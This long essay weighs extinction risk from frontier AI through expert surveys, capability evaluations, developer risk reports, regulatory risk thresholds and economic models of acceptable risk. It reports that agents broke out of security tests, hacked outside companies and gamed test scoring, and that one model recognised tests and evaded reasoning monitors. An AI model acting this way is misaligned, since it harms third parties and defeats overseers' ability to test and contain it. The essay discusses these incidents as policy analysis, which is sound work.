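Only about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. If worried people were more likely to reply, the estimates would be too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this bias explains much of the 2023 result. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people quit when they saw the questions about extinction. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Campaigners are therefore unlikely to have produced the figure, but many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the question.

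Selection can greatly affect the results in other samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked almost the same question beforehand, gave a mean answer of 50.5%. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and most of them were probably worried already. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that published interviews with 12 current and former employees of frontier developers, admits that its sample isn't representative either. In Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, one of the 12 likens the chance of extinction to a coin toss.

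The AI Impacts results are compatible with a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers that seems to contradict them. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes from the UCL survey that most researchers are not concerned, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. But somebody can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% of researchers thought that false information made with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. AI Impacts also objects that the UCL survey had a response rate of just 4%.

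*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 models with those of researchers. The models probably picked up the 10% figure from articles about surveys of researchers, so it shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

### Why they disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while the other expected advanced systems to develop their own drives, including self-preservation. Despite this split, 77% of all respondents thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

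The least worried people were also the least familiar with the theory of AI safety. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Field takes the link between familiarity and worry as a reason to teach the concepts more widely. But people who already fear AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so the worry could have come first. The safety researchers, only about ten people and mostly from a single fellowship programme, knew less than the academics about some standard parts of machine learning.

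Experts on AI may also be poor forecasters of its effects on society. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance that AI would compress six years of progress into two. Superforecasters, who have good records on many kinds of questions, gave 8%. Neither group has, or can acquire, a record of predicting human extinction.

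Saeri and colleagues asked their panel a narrower question, about the next five years, and described each level of harm. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% if nobody adds more safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Their definition of catastrophe includes very large financial losses, which a bad enough cyberattack could cause without killing anyone. This 10% therefore describes a much milder event than the 10% in the AI Impacts survey, and the two figures don't confirm each other.

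### What a test can measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do in a purpose-built setting. For biology, testers may give the model problems that experienced virologists find hard, or compare plans made by people with and without the model. For cyberattacks, they have the model attack an imitation network that has weaknesses. They also test for misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They give the model a chance to gain by lying or breaking a rule, and see whether it does.

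If a model breaks into the imitation network, that proves it has the ability. The testers learn much less from a failure, because they may have given the model poor instructions or too little time, and somebody else may get more out of it six months later with better software around it.

It is also hard to rule out rare failures by testing. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests. Its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because a model that fails that often would pass all 1,000 about one time in 20 (0.997<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million tasks. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

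That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, which developers have increasing reason to doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. Thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes both findings from OpenAI and expects future Astra models to always recognise tests unless the company changes course. More testing of the same kind doesn't help much against a model that can recognise the tests.

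### What the developers conclude

Developers publish their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Of the two upper levels on OpenAI's scale, "High" means roughly that a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" that it could open new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, rated the company's two new models Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. One of them, Astra, was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for speeding up AI research. These ratings describe what a model could do, not how likely it is to cause harm once OpenAI has added safeguards.

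Anthropic uses different categories. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop new methods of cyberattack, and judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment to be "low".

Anthropic reached the same conclusions on biology and misalignment for its more capable Mythos 5.2 in November. In one exercise, teams used the model on a demanding project involving viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. But no team's plan scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and the model overestimated the originality of its ideas. Thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model probably isn't past the threshold for new weapons, but complains that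 nobody has said what result would have shown that it was. He disputes Anthropic's finding on the automation of AI research, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up such research inside the company about 1.9 times. But METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, so it doesn't quite settle whether Anthropic's finding was right.

"Low" is not a number, and it depends on a long argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, the company called it "very unlikely" that a model was severely misaligned across the board without anyone having noticed. It offered four reasons:

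- its experience with earlier models
- its experiments with training processes designed to make a model misbehave
- the particular way it had trained the models in question
- its tests of how those models behave

Each reason alone made hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they make it "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. If a model could hide its aims, though, its predecessors might have hidden theirs too, and the first and last reasons would fail together. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale.

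Outsiders do some of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes alignment tests by the British government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research. But the developer still sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. A finding that one model poses low risk doesn't contradict Evan Hubinger's estimate of an over 10% chance of extinction within a decade, because he was thinking of future models.

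### Novices in a laboratory

A model that answers virology questions well may still be of little use to somebody with no laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial that tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups then attempted tasks that resembled the steps in making a virus.

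The trial found no significant difference between people with and without models on its main measure, completing the core tasks. Four people with models succeeded (about 5.2%), as did five without (about 6.6%). Those with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, although chance could explain that gap too.

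This trial is the best direct evidence against the fear that chatbots already let amateurs make weapons. But so few people in either group finished that, by a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the success rate about seven times in ten. The participants were also novices, using models from mid-2025. A trained biologist with a specific gap in her knowledge might gain much more from a model, though she is also more likely to succeed without one.

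### When the agents got out

Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. It then invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. According to Smartmania, they found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to game it.

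Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. None of these accounts mentions a death or an injury.

The incidents are strong evidence about how well developers can control their agents. Two of the leading developers wrongly believed that they had isolated theirs. Hugging Face disclosed one incident before OpenAI knew what its agents had done, and the earliest break-in by Anthropic's agents came more than three months before it was disclosed. There may also have been break-ins that nobody noticed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists containment during research first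 among the company's defences.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The agents were taking part in security tests, so their testers wanted them to hack, though not to hack real companies. At Hugging Face they were trying to get a better score, not power over anyone, and they stopped once people intervened. An agent trying to survive would need to keep itself running somewhere else while its developer searched for it, and nothing here suggests that these agents could have done that. But they did real damage while pursuing a trivial goal, and safety researchers had long predicted behaviour of that kind.

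The amount by which the incidents should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on their starting estimate. Suppose such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone who started at 10% should now be at about 18%, and someone who started at 0.1% should be at 0.2%. Both have doubled their odds, but they still disagree almost as much as before.

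### AI as normal technology

The best-known alternative to the catastrophic picture comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can keep control of AI and that its effects will arrive over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so AI could still matter a great deal.

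They begin with how fast a technology spreads. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, customers have to adopt them, and whole organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories around them, which took about 40 years. Uses where mistakes are dangerous spread more slowly still, because hospitals and airlines want proof that a system is reliable. A high exam score isn't enough, because a model can pass the American bar exam without being able to do most of what lawyers do.

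This slowness leaves room for ordinary safeguards. A bank won't let an AI system manage its accounts if the system has already mismanaged its calendar. If a system tends to deceive people or seize more access than it needs, its users should find out during minor tasks and refuse to trust it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them, with help from audits, monitoring and strict limits on access. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, and think nobody can estimate its probability reliably enough to guide policy.

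They would also rather help society absorb shocks and recover from them than restrict models. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put most of the defences at the point of attack, in email filters and better-protected software. They argue that limiting powerful models to a few trusted companies would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge of how to build them spreads. They add that it would concentrate power and leave society unprepared if a restricted model got out.

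Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this view well. Experts on a forecasting panel cited by Portfolio expect generative AI to assist with only 18% of American working hours by 2030. The laboratory trial found the kind of gap between knowledge and practice that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The break-ins had familiar causes, such as poor isolation and badly configured tests, and the companies responded by pausing and adding monitoring, as an airline might ground a type of aircraft.

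The Hugging Face attack fits poorly with the argument that slow adoption limits the risk, because most of the agents in it were running a model that no customer had ever used. The caution of hospitals and banks doesn't protect against a model that does damage before anyone has offered it to them. Adoption is also fastest inside the frontier companies. At Anthropic, for example, Claude already writes most of the code. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that even a much better model would have to pass through slow institutions before it changed the world. That is a fair answer for unemployment or medical errors, but not for a model that escapes from its developer.

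Resilience also helps only when the damage can be repaired, as it could be at Hugging Face, and extinction can't be. Relying on resilience alone therefore assumes that the chance of an unrecoverable disaster is very small, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Who has to prove it

When nobody can measure a risk, the outcome of the argument may depend on who has to prove their case. Critics cannot prove that frontier AI is dangerous, since surveys are guesses and the incidents killed no one. Developers cannot prove that it is safe either, because no number of tests can show it.

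The usual argument for putting the burden of proof on critics is that nobody can prove a negative. An inventor who had to rule out every imaginable disaster could never sell anything, and patients would wait longer for treatments because of dangers that might not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that restricting AI on the basis of speculation may create new dangers, such as leaving a handful of companies with too much power.

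The burden of proof seems to belong with the developer, though, for a practical reason as well as the moral ones. Unless it gives others access, only the developer can test an unreleased model or read the logs after its agents escape. If critics had to produce the evidence, a company would benefit from not looking for it. A government can also lift an unnecessary restriction later, but it can't undo a catastrophe. This favours caution but doesn't settle how much, because delay also harms people, as Bostrom argues.

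Courts divide the burden of proof in a way that would help here. One party first has to produce enough evidence to make the question worth answering, and the other may then have to respond. Critics of frontier AI have surely produced that much. They can point to hundreds of researchers who put the chance of extinction or something like it at 10% or more, to developers' own ratings of their models, and to the break-ins. AI Impacts makes a similarly modest claim for its surveys. It doesn't think the forecasts are very reliable, but says they disprove the idea that nobody in the field is worried. It also says that every policy on AI already relies on somebody's guess.

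Low estimates of the risk are no more reliable than high ones. As a reader of Hanania's essay pointed out in the comments, some optimists may give low estimates because they expect governments to regulate AI in time. Those estimates would not be an argument against regulation, because they assume it will happen.

The developer's part is easier to define if "safe" means that the risk is below a stated limit rather than zero. A precise estimate may then be unnecessary. Another of Hanania's readers thought that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, because both are far too high. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey in which most of the national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Nobody can compare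 Anthropic's "low" with such a limit until the company says how low it is.

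## How much risk is too much?

Regulators in several older industries have written such limits down as numbers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected examples to see what AI developers could borrow from them:

| Activity | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US civil aviation | Failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
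| British nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Dutch nuclear power | Accidents that kill 1,000 people | 1 in a billion per year |

These limits are hard to compare because they use different units. If every failure covered by the aviation limit were fatal, a pilot who flew 800 hours a year at exactly that limit would run a yearly risk of death of 0.8 in a million. That is just within the range British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable.

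The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals relative to the dangers people already faced. A power station should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying of cancer. About five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the first goal allows an added risk of about one in two million a year. In 1983 the commission considered individuals within a mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles, and compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. It uses the goals to judge whether plants in general need new safeguards.

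Between the two British limits, a plant may run only if its operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Suppose a plant exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a one in 50,000 risk of death each year, or four expected deaths over 20 years, and a better filter would prevent two of them. If the authorities value preventing a death at £2 million, the filter is worth £4 million. The operator would probably still have to fit it at a cost of £8 million, because operators can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A cost of £400 million would meet that test. The rule makes operators keep improving their plants after they have met the upper limit. Critics think it is vague, makes firms too cautious and discourages innovation.

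### Deaths that come together

A limit on one person's risk does not account for how many people would die at once. Safety engineers use an F/N diagram for this. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least that many people. Engineers plot a curve for a plant, which slopes downwards because an accident that kills 100 people also counts as one that kills at least ten. The regulator draws a line that the curve must stay below.

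The Dutch nuclear regulator allows an accident that kills ten people at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 1,000 people at most once in a billion years. The larger accident kills 100 times as many people but must be 10,000 times as rare. If the regulator cared only about the average number of deaths, it would require the larger accident to be only 100 times as rare.

Regulators disagree much more about large accidents than about individual deaths. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, perhaps because they copied the figure from each other. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the risk they accept ranges from one in a million a year in British rules for transporting dangerous substances to one in 100 billion a year in Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations.

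### Extinction by the same standards

Suppose frontier AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction over the next 20 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a year, since 0.995<sup>20</sup> is about 0.90. Everyone alive would then face a yearly risk of death about 50 times the British ceiling for a nuclear plant. The chance of extinction over 20 years would have to be below about 0.2% to stay under the ceiling, and below about one in 50,000 to be broadly acceptable. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade implies a yearly risk more than 100 times the ceiling.

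The 10% figure is a guess. An estimate of 0.1% would put the risk from AI within the ceiling, but developers would still have to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable.

Even so, comparing individual risks understates how bad extinction would be, because a limit on individual risk, like Starr's deaths per person-hour, doesn't distinguish separate deaths from deaths that happen together. If each of the world's eight billion people had a separate one in 10,000 risk of dying each year, about 800,000 would die every year, which is fewer than die on the roads. The survivors would find out what had gone wrong and carry on. If everyone instead shared a single risk of that size, there would be about a 1% chance each century that everybody died.

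The Dutch line shows how much difference this can make. Extended to eight billion deaths, it would allow extinction about once in 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> years, which is several trillion times the age of the universe. Its designers never meant it to cover extinction, and nobody could prove that any activity met it. But a line based only on average deaths, starting from the same point, would still allow extinction just once in 80 trillion years.

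### Limits without accident records

Showing that AI meets a limit is harder than showing that an aircraft does. A billion flight-hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test a new aircraft for that long. Engineers instead measure how often each part fails and combine the results. If two hydraulic systems each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Airlines then fly millions of hours a year, and investigators study the crashes.

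AI developers have no comparable failure rates, and two safeguards on a model may fail for the same reason, for example because the model recognises the tests that each safeguard relies on. Koessler and colleagues add that nobody has all the information needed to estimate the risk. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might misuse the models and which targets are vulnerable.

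What a limit should apply to is also unclear. American regulators used to set separate limits for rocket launches of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. An AI regulator would have to choose between a limit for each model, each developer or the whole industry. If each of five developers ran an independent extinction risk of one in 10,000 a year, the world would face a risk of about one in 2,000 a year. Adding up risks is less of a problem with nuclear plants because most of them endanger different neighbours.

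Finally, the older limits reflect the benefits of the activities they cover. A developer could fairly argue that AI might do much more good than another power station, so people should accept more risk from it.

### The Faust parameter

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk that a person would accept for the sake of AI. The name refers to the scholar in the legend who sold his soul to the devil. Aaronson put his own parameter at 2%. According to Häggström, he reasoned that AI might save us from the many other things that could wipe us out.

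Suppose that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered plagues, carry a 4% chance of extinction, and that safe AI would halve it. Without AI, humanity has a 96% chance of surviving. With AI, the chance is 98% × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk from AI itself, and this is higher than 96% as long as *p* is below about 2%. So on these invented figures, Aaronson's parameter is about right even if AI has no other benefits. But the calculation assumes that AI makes none of the other dangers worse, which would be false if a model helped somebody create a plague.

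Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, made a more careful comparison of this kind and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to gamble even more. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce total risk, for example if it encouraged such people to launch a dangerous system sooner.

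Häggström objects to applying the Faust parameter to each release separately, because every new model would repeat the risk. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35. At the rate it released models this autumn, Anthropic alone would reach 35 releases in about 19 months. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

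The assumption of independence may be too pessimistic. Part of the 2% may come from doubt about whether models of this type can be dangerous at all. If they can't, none of the 35 releases will cause a catastrophe, and if they can, the first release might cause one. The total risk would then stay close to 2%. But a more capable model can do things that its predecessors could not, so surviving GPT-5 is only weak evidence that GPT-9 is safe. The total risk for 35 releases at 2% each would probably be somewhere between 2% and 51%.

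Häggström won't state his own Faust parameter, except that it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

### Eight thousand expected deaths

British regulators would call a one-in-a-million yearly risk to an individual broadly acceptable. But Häggström calculated that the same odds of human extinction amount to 8,000 expected deaths, which he called "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

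Some philosophers distrust calculations like this because they can make even tiny risks seem unacceptable. Bostrom estimated how many people might live if humanity spread to other galaxies. On some of his estimates, even a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of extinction comes to trillions of expected deaths. By that standard, nobody could justify even crossing a street, which Häggström gives as an example of a negligible risk. The problem resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God.

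Ignoring any chance below a certain level would avoid this, but it would let a company divide a large risk into many small ones. If one in a million is small enough to ignore, 10,000 decisions at that level would carry a total risk of about 1%, and nobody would have to justify any of them.

Häggström gives serious weight to the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but he would not forbid a release because of that figure alone. The dispute matters less for frontier AI than it might seem, since few of the people who fear extinction put its chance that low. A 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths, which one can take seriously without settling how to treat tiny probabilities.

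Counting expected deaths can also favour a release. About 170,000 people die every day, so the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk are about as many as occur in just over an hour. If a release with that risk brought forward a cure for old age and most diseases by two hours, it would on average save more lives than it took.

### What waiting costs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. Superintelligence might end deaths from old age, help people avoid wars, and help them defend themselves against new biological weapons. On this view, refusing to build it is also unsafe, and each year of delay means tens of millions of deaths that it could have prevented.

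His calculation that a risk of up to 97% could be worth taking compared launching at once with never launching. He also asks how long to wait if safety research is making a launch less dangerous. He assumes people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives them 40 more years on average. Suppose launching now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and research reduces this risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by one percentage point, but 2.5% of people die in the meantime and miss the chance of a very long life, so launching now is better. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of research lowers it by five points, so waiting is worthwhile.

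In general, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *m*′)],

where *p* is the present risk, *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and *m* and *m*′ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. Bostrom gives these results, among others:

| Risk if launched now | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
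|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime if research is slow, and a short wait is enough if it is fast. One of the startling results is that launching immediately is best at a 50% risk of killing everyone, but this depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the best delay in the same case is 29 years.

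Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. The 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. His figure is higher because he assumes the same constant risk of death at every age. With 0.8% in the formula, a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting about four years, whereas 2.5% favours an immediate launch.

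Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled the rest of their life or ended it at once. Some of his models therefore give each extra year of life less value than the one before. This makes the best delay before launch only slightly longer. In one case, the best policy changes from launching at once to waiting 1.1 years.

In a more elaborate model, Bostrom assumes that safety research would go fastest just after a superintelligent system became available, because researchers could then study the system itself. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. This advice is risky if a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

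People who are old, ill or poor generally have the most to gain from an earlier launch and the least to lose. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to favour launching earlier, provided they received the new treatments.

Bostrom also warns that a pause could do harm. AI work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips might keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance dangerously fast afterwards. A temporary pause might also become permanent. He is more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, as Anthropic is doing with its six-week delay.

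Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". Bostrom himself says that any overall judgement would have to take account of important factors he left out, including future generations. Longer delays could also make sense if ordinary medicine began to slow ageing. For example, he thinks it might be reasonable to wait 50 years for safer AI if we expected age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years.

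### The value of getting richer

AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk this would be worth. He supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it.

He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The AI gives people 10% more consumption, so they should use it. If the chance of extinction were 2%, the loss would be 12%, and they should switch it off immediately.

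As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, and a year of life is worth more compared with what they consume. At some point the 1% risk costs as much as the growth is worth, and they should stop. How soon they reach it depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. Jones's results for a 1% yearly risk depend heavily on it:

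| γ | How long to use the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Even in the cautious rows, the yearly risk is 100 times the British nuclear limit, because growth of 10% a year is worth far more than another power station.

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a maximum that no amount of money can exceed. By Jones's figures, the average American is already at six-sevenths of that maximum if γ is 2. Infinite wealth would add only the remaining seventh, and ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide about half of that gain anyway, after discounting. So even infinite wealth tomorrow would justify a one-off extinction risk of only about 7%, or 2.6% if γ is 3.

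Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than higher incomes do, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. Jones considers AI that brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable one-off risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% if γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if γ is 3. Much of the case for taking a large risk therefore depends on medicine, as Bostrom's does.

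Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy a future that counts for more. If AI also makes people live longer, the acceptable risk can rise above 90% in a case where Jones discounts the future very little, because all the later generations would live longer too.

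Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". He wanted to show what the answer depends on, not whether to shut AI down. His basic model leaves out safety research, although he says it may be best to delay AI while the risk can still be reduced. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses. Houlden later corrected an error in the code, and in the corrected version some pauses are worthwhile.

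Jones also adds up everyone's wellbeing, so a 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of one person in ten. The Dutch nuclear regulator would presumably reject this equivalence, because it treats many deaths in one accident as worse than the same number of separate deaths.

The model implies that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra income would improve their lives more. If γ is 2 or more, the heads of frontier companies should be among the most cautious people. They may continue developing frontier AI because they think the risk is small, or because they want something other than money.

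### Who should set the limit

Jones and Bostrom start from different assumptions and reach such different answers that a regulator can't just look up the right limit. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators set limits in three main ways: they look at the risks people already accept, as Starr did, copy another industry's limit, or weigh the costs against the benefits. AI may need the last approach, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits.

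Few regulators have systematically worked out how much risk is acceptable. Shipping regulators started with aviation, which has good accident records, and used airlines' revenue to estimate how much society benefits from flying for each death it causes. They then applied the same ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

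A regulator weighing harms against benefits must decide which ones to count. It might count deaths from a biological weapon made with a model's help, but not the harm to workers who lost their jobs to AI. It would also need a baseline for measuring the risk a model adds. A developer could argue that its model adds little danger because a rival's is nearly as capable. If the regulator accepts this argument from every developer, they can all act recklessly.

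Whether the burden of precautions should affect the limit on risk is also a question of values. A regulator can allow more risk when precautions are more burdensome, or set a fixed ceiling and consider the burden only below it, as the British do. For frontier AI, the main burden may be delay. If so, a regulator applying ALARP would have to decide whether delaying new treatments by a year would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, which would mean settling much of the argument about Bostrom's daily deaths.

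The regulator also has to decide which mistake is worse, stopping a safe model or allowing a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to leave a wider margin of safety for harms that are larger and harder to reverse. For example, suppose a regulator wanted to keep the chance of extinction over 20 years below 0.2%, but thought estimates could be ten times too low. It would then have to reject any plan with an estimated risk above 0.02%.

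Companies currently decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, usually without saying so. In 2018 Google promised that, where an application carried a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. This limit was very vague and left the judgement to Google.

Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limit, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm falls on outsiders. Aaronson's acceptance of a 2% risk for himself would not give a company the right to impose it on anyone else. But a regulator would have biases too. An American regulator might tolerate more risk to stay ahead of China, and most of the people exposed could not vote for the government that appointed it.

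A regulator would also depend on the companies for much of its information, and they would have a reason to give low estimates of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the regulator could check the estimates itself or require outside assessors. They think estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a model goes ahead, but they want developers to start experimenting with numerical limits now. A company should choose its limit before it estimates the risk, because otherwise it will be tempted to call whatever level it finds acceptable.

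## How do tiered controls on frontier AI work?

A company that has chosen a limit, such as a 0.02% chance of extinction over 20 years, still has to decide what to do with a particular model. It can't measure that chance directly, and studying every model as a possible cause of extinction would be impractical, since most do harmless tasks such as sorting photographs or finishing sentences in emails. Tiered oversight addresses both problems by starting with something easy to measure and requiring closer study only of models that give cause for concern.

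Airports screen luggage in much the same way. Every bag goes through a scanner, staff open a few of them, and now and then a bag doesn't fly. For AI there are four steps:

1. A cheap filter picks out the models worth examining. It is usually the amount of computation that went into training.
2. Testers find out what each of those models can do, and the results place it in a tier.
3. Each tier carries duties. A low one may only require the developer to publish its test results, while a higher one may require it to block dangerous requests and guard the model against theft.
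4. A developer that can't meet the duties of a tier must hold the model back. In the top tier it may have to stop training as well.

### Compute, capability and risk

People often mix up three kinds of threshold. Koessler and colleagues give each its own use:

| Threshold | What it measures | What it is good for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The number of operations in training | Filtering models early and cheaply | It is a very rough guide to danger |
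| Capability | What a model can do in tests | Triggering extra safeguards | It leaves out who might misuse the model and how well society could cope |
| Risk | The likelihood and severity of harm | Working out where the capability thresholds belong | Nobody can yet estimate it reliably |

A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before paying for it, which gives it time to prepare. Existing laws set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A single chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the higher figure, so no developer crosses it by accident.

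Capability tests measure potential harm more closely, but they don't account for who can use the model. A model that can design a nerve agent is much more dangerous if anybody can download it than if only 50 vetted chemists can use it. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. A company can then be too strict about one danger and too lax about another without noticing. If it wrote both limits in expected deaths, it might find that it was accepting ten times as many from cyberattacks as from biological weapons.

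They therefore recommend that a company or regulator first state how much risk of harm it accepts, then work out which abilities would take a model past that level, and from then on test mainly for those abilities.

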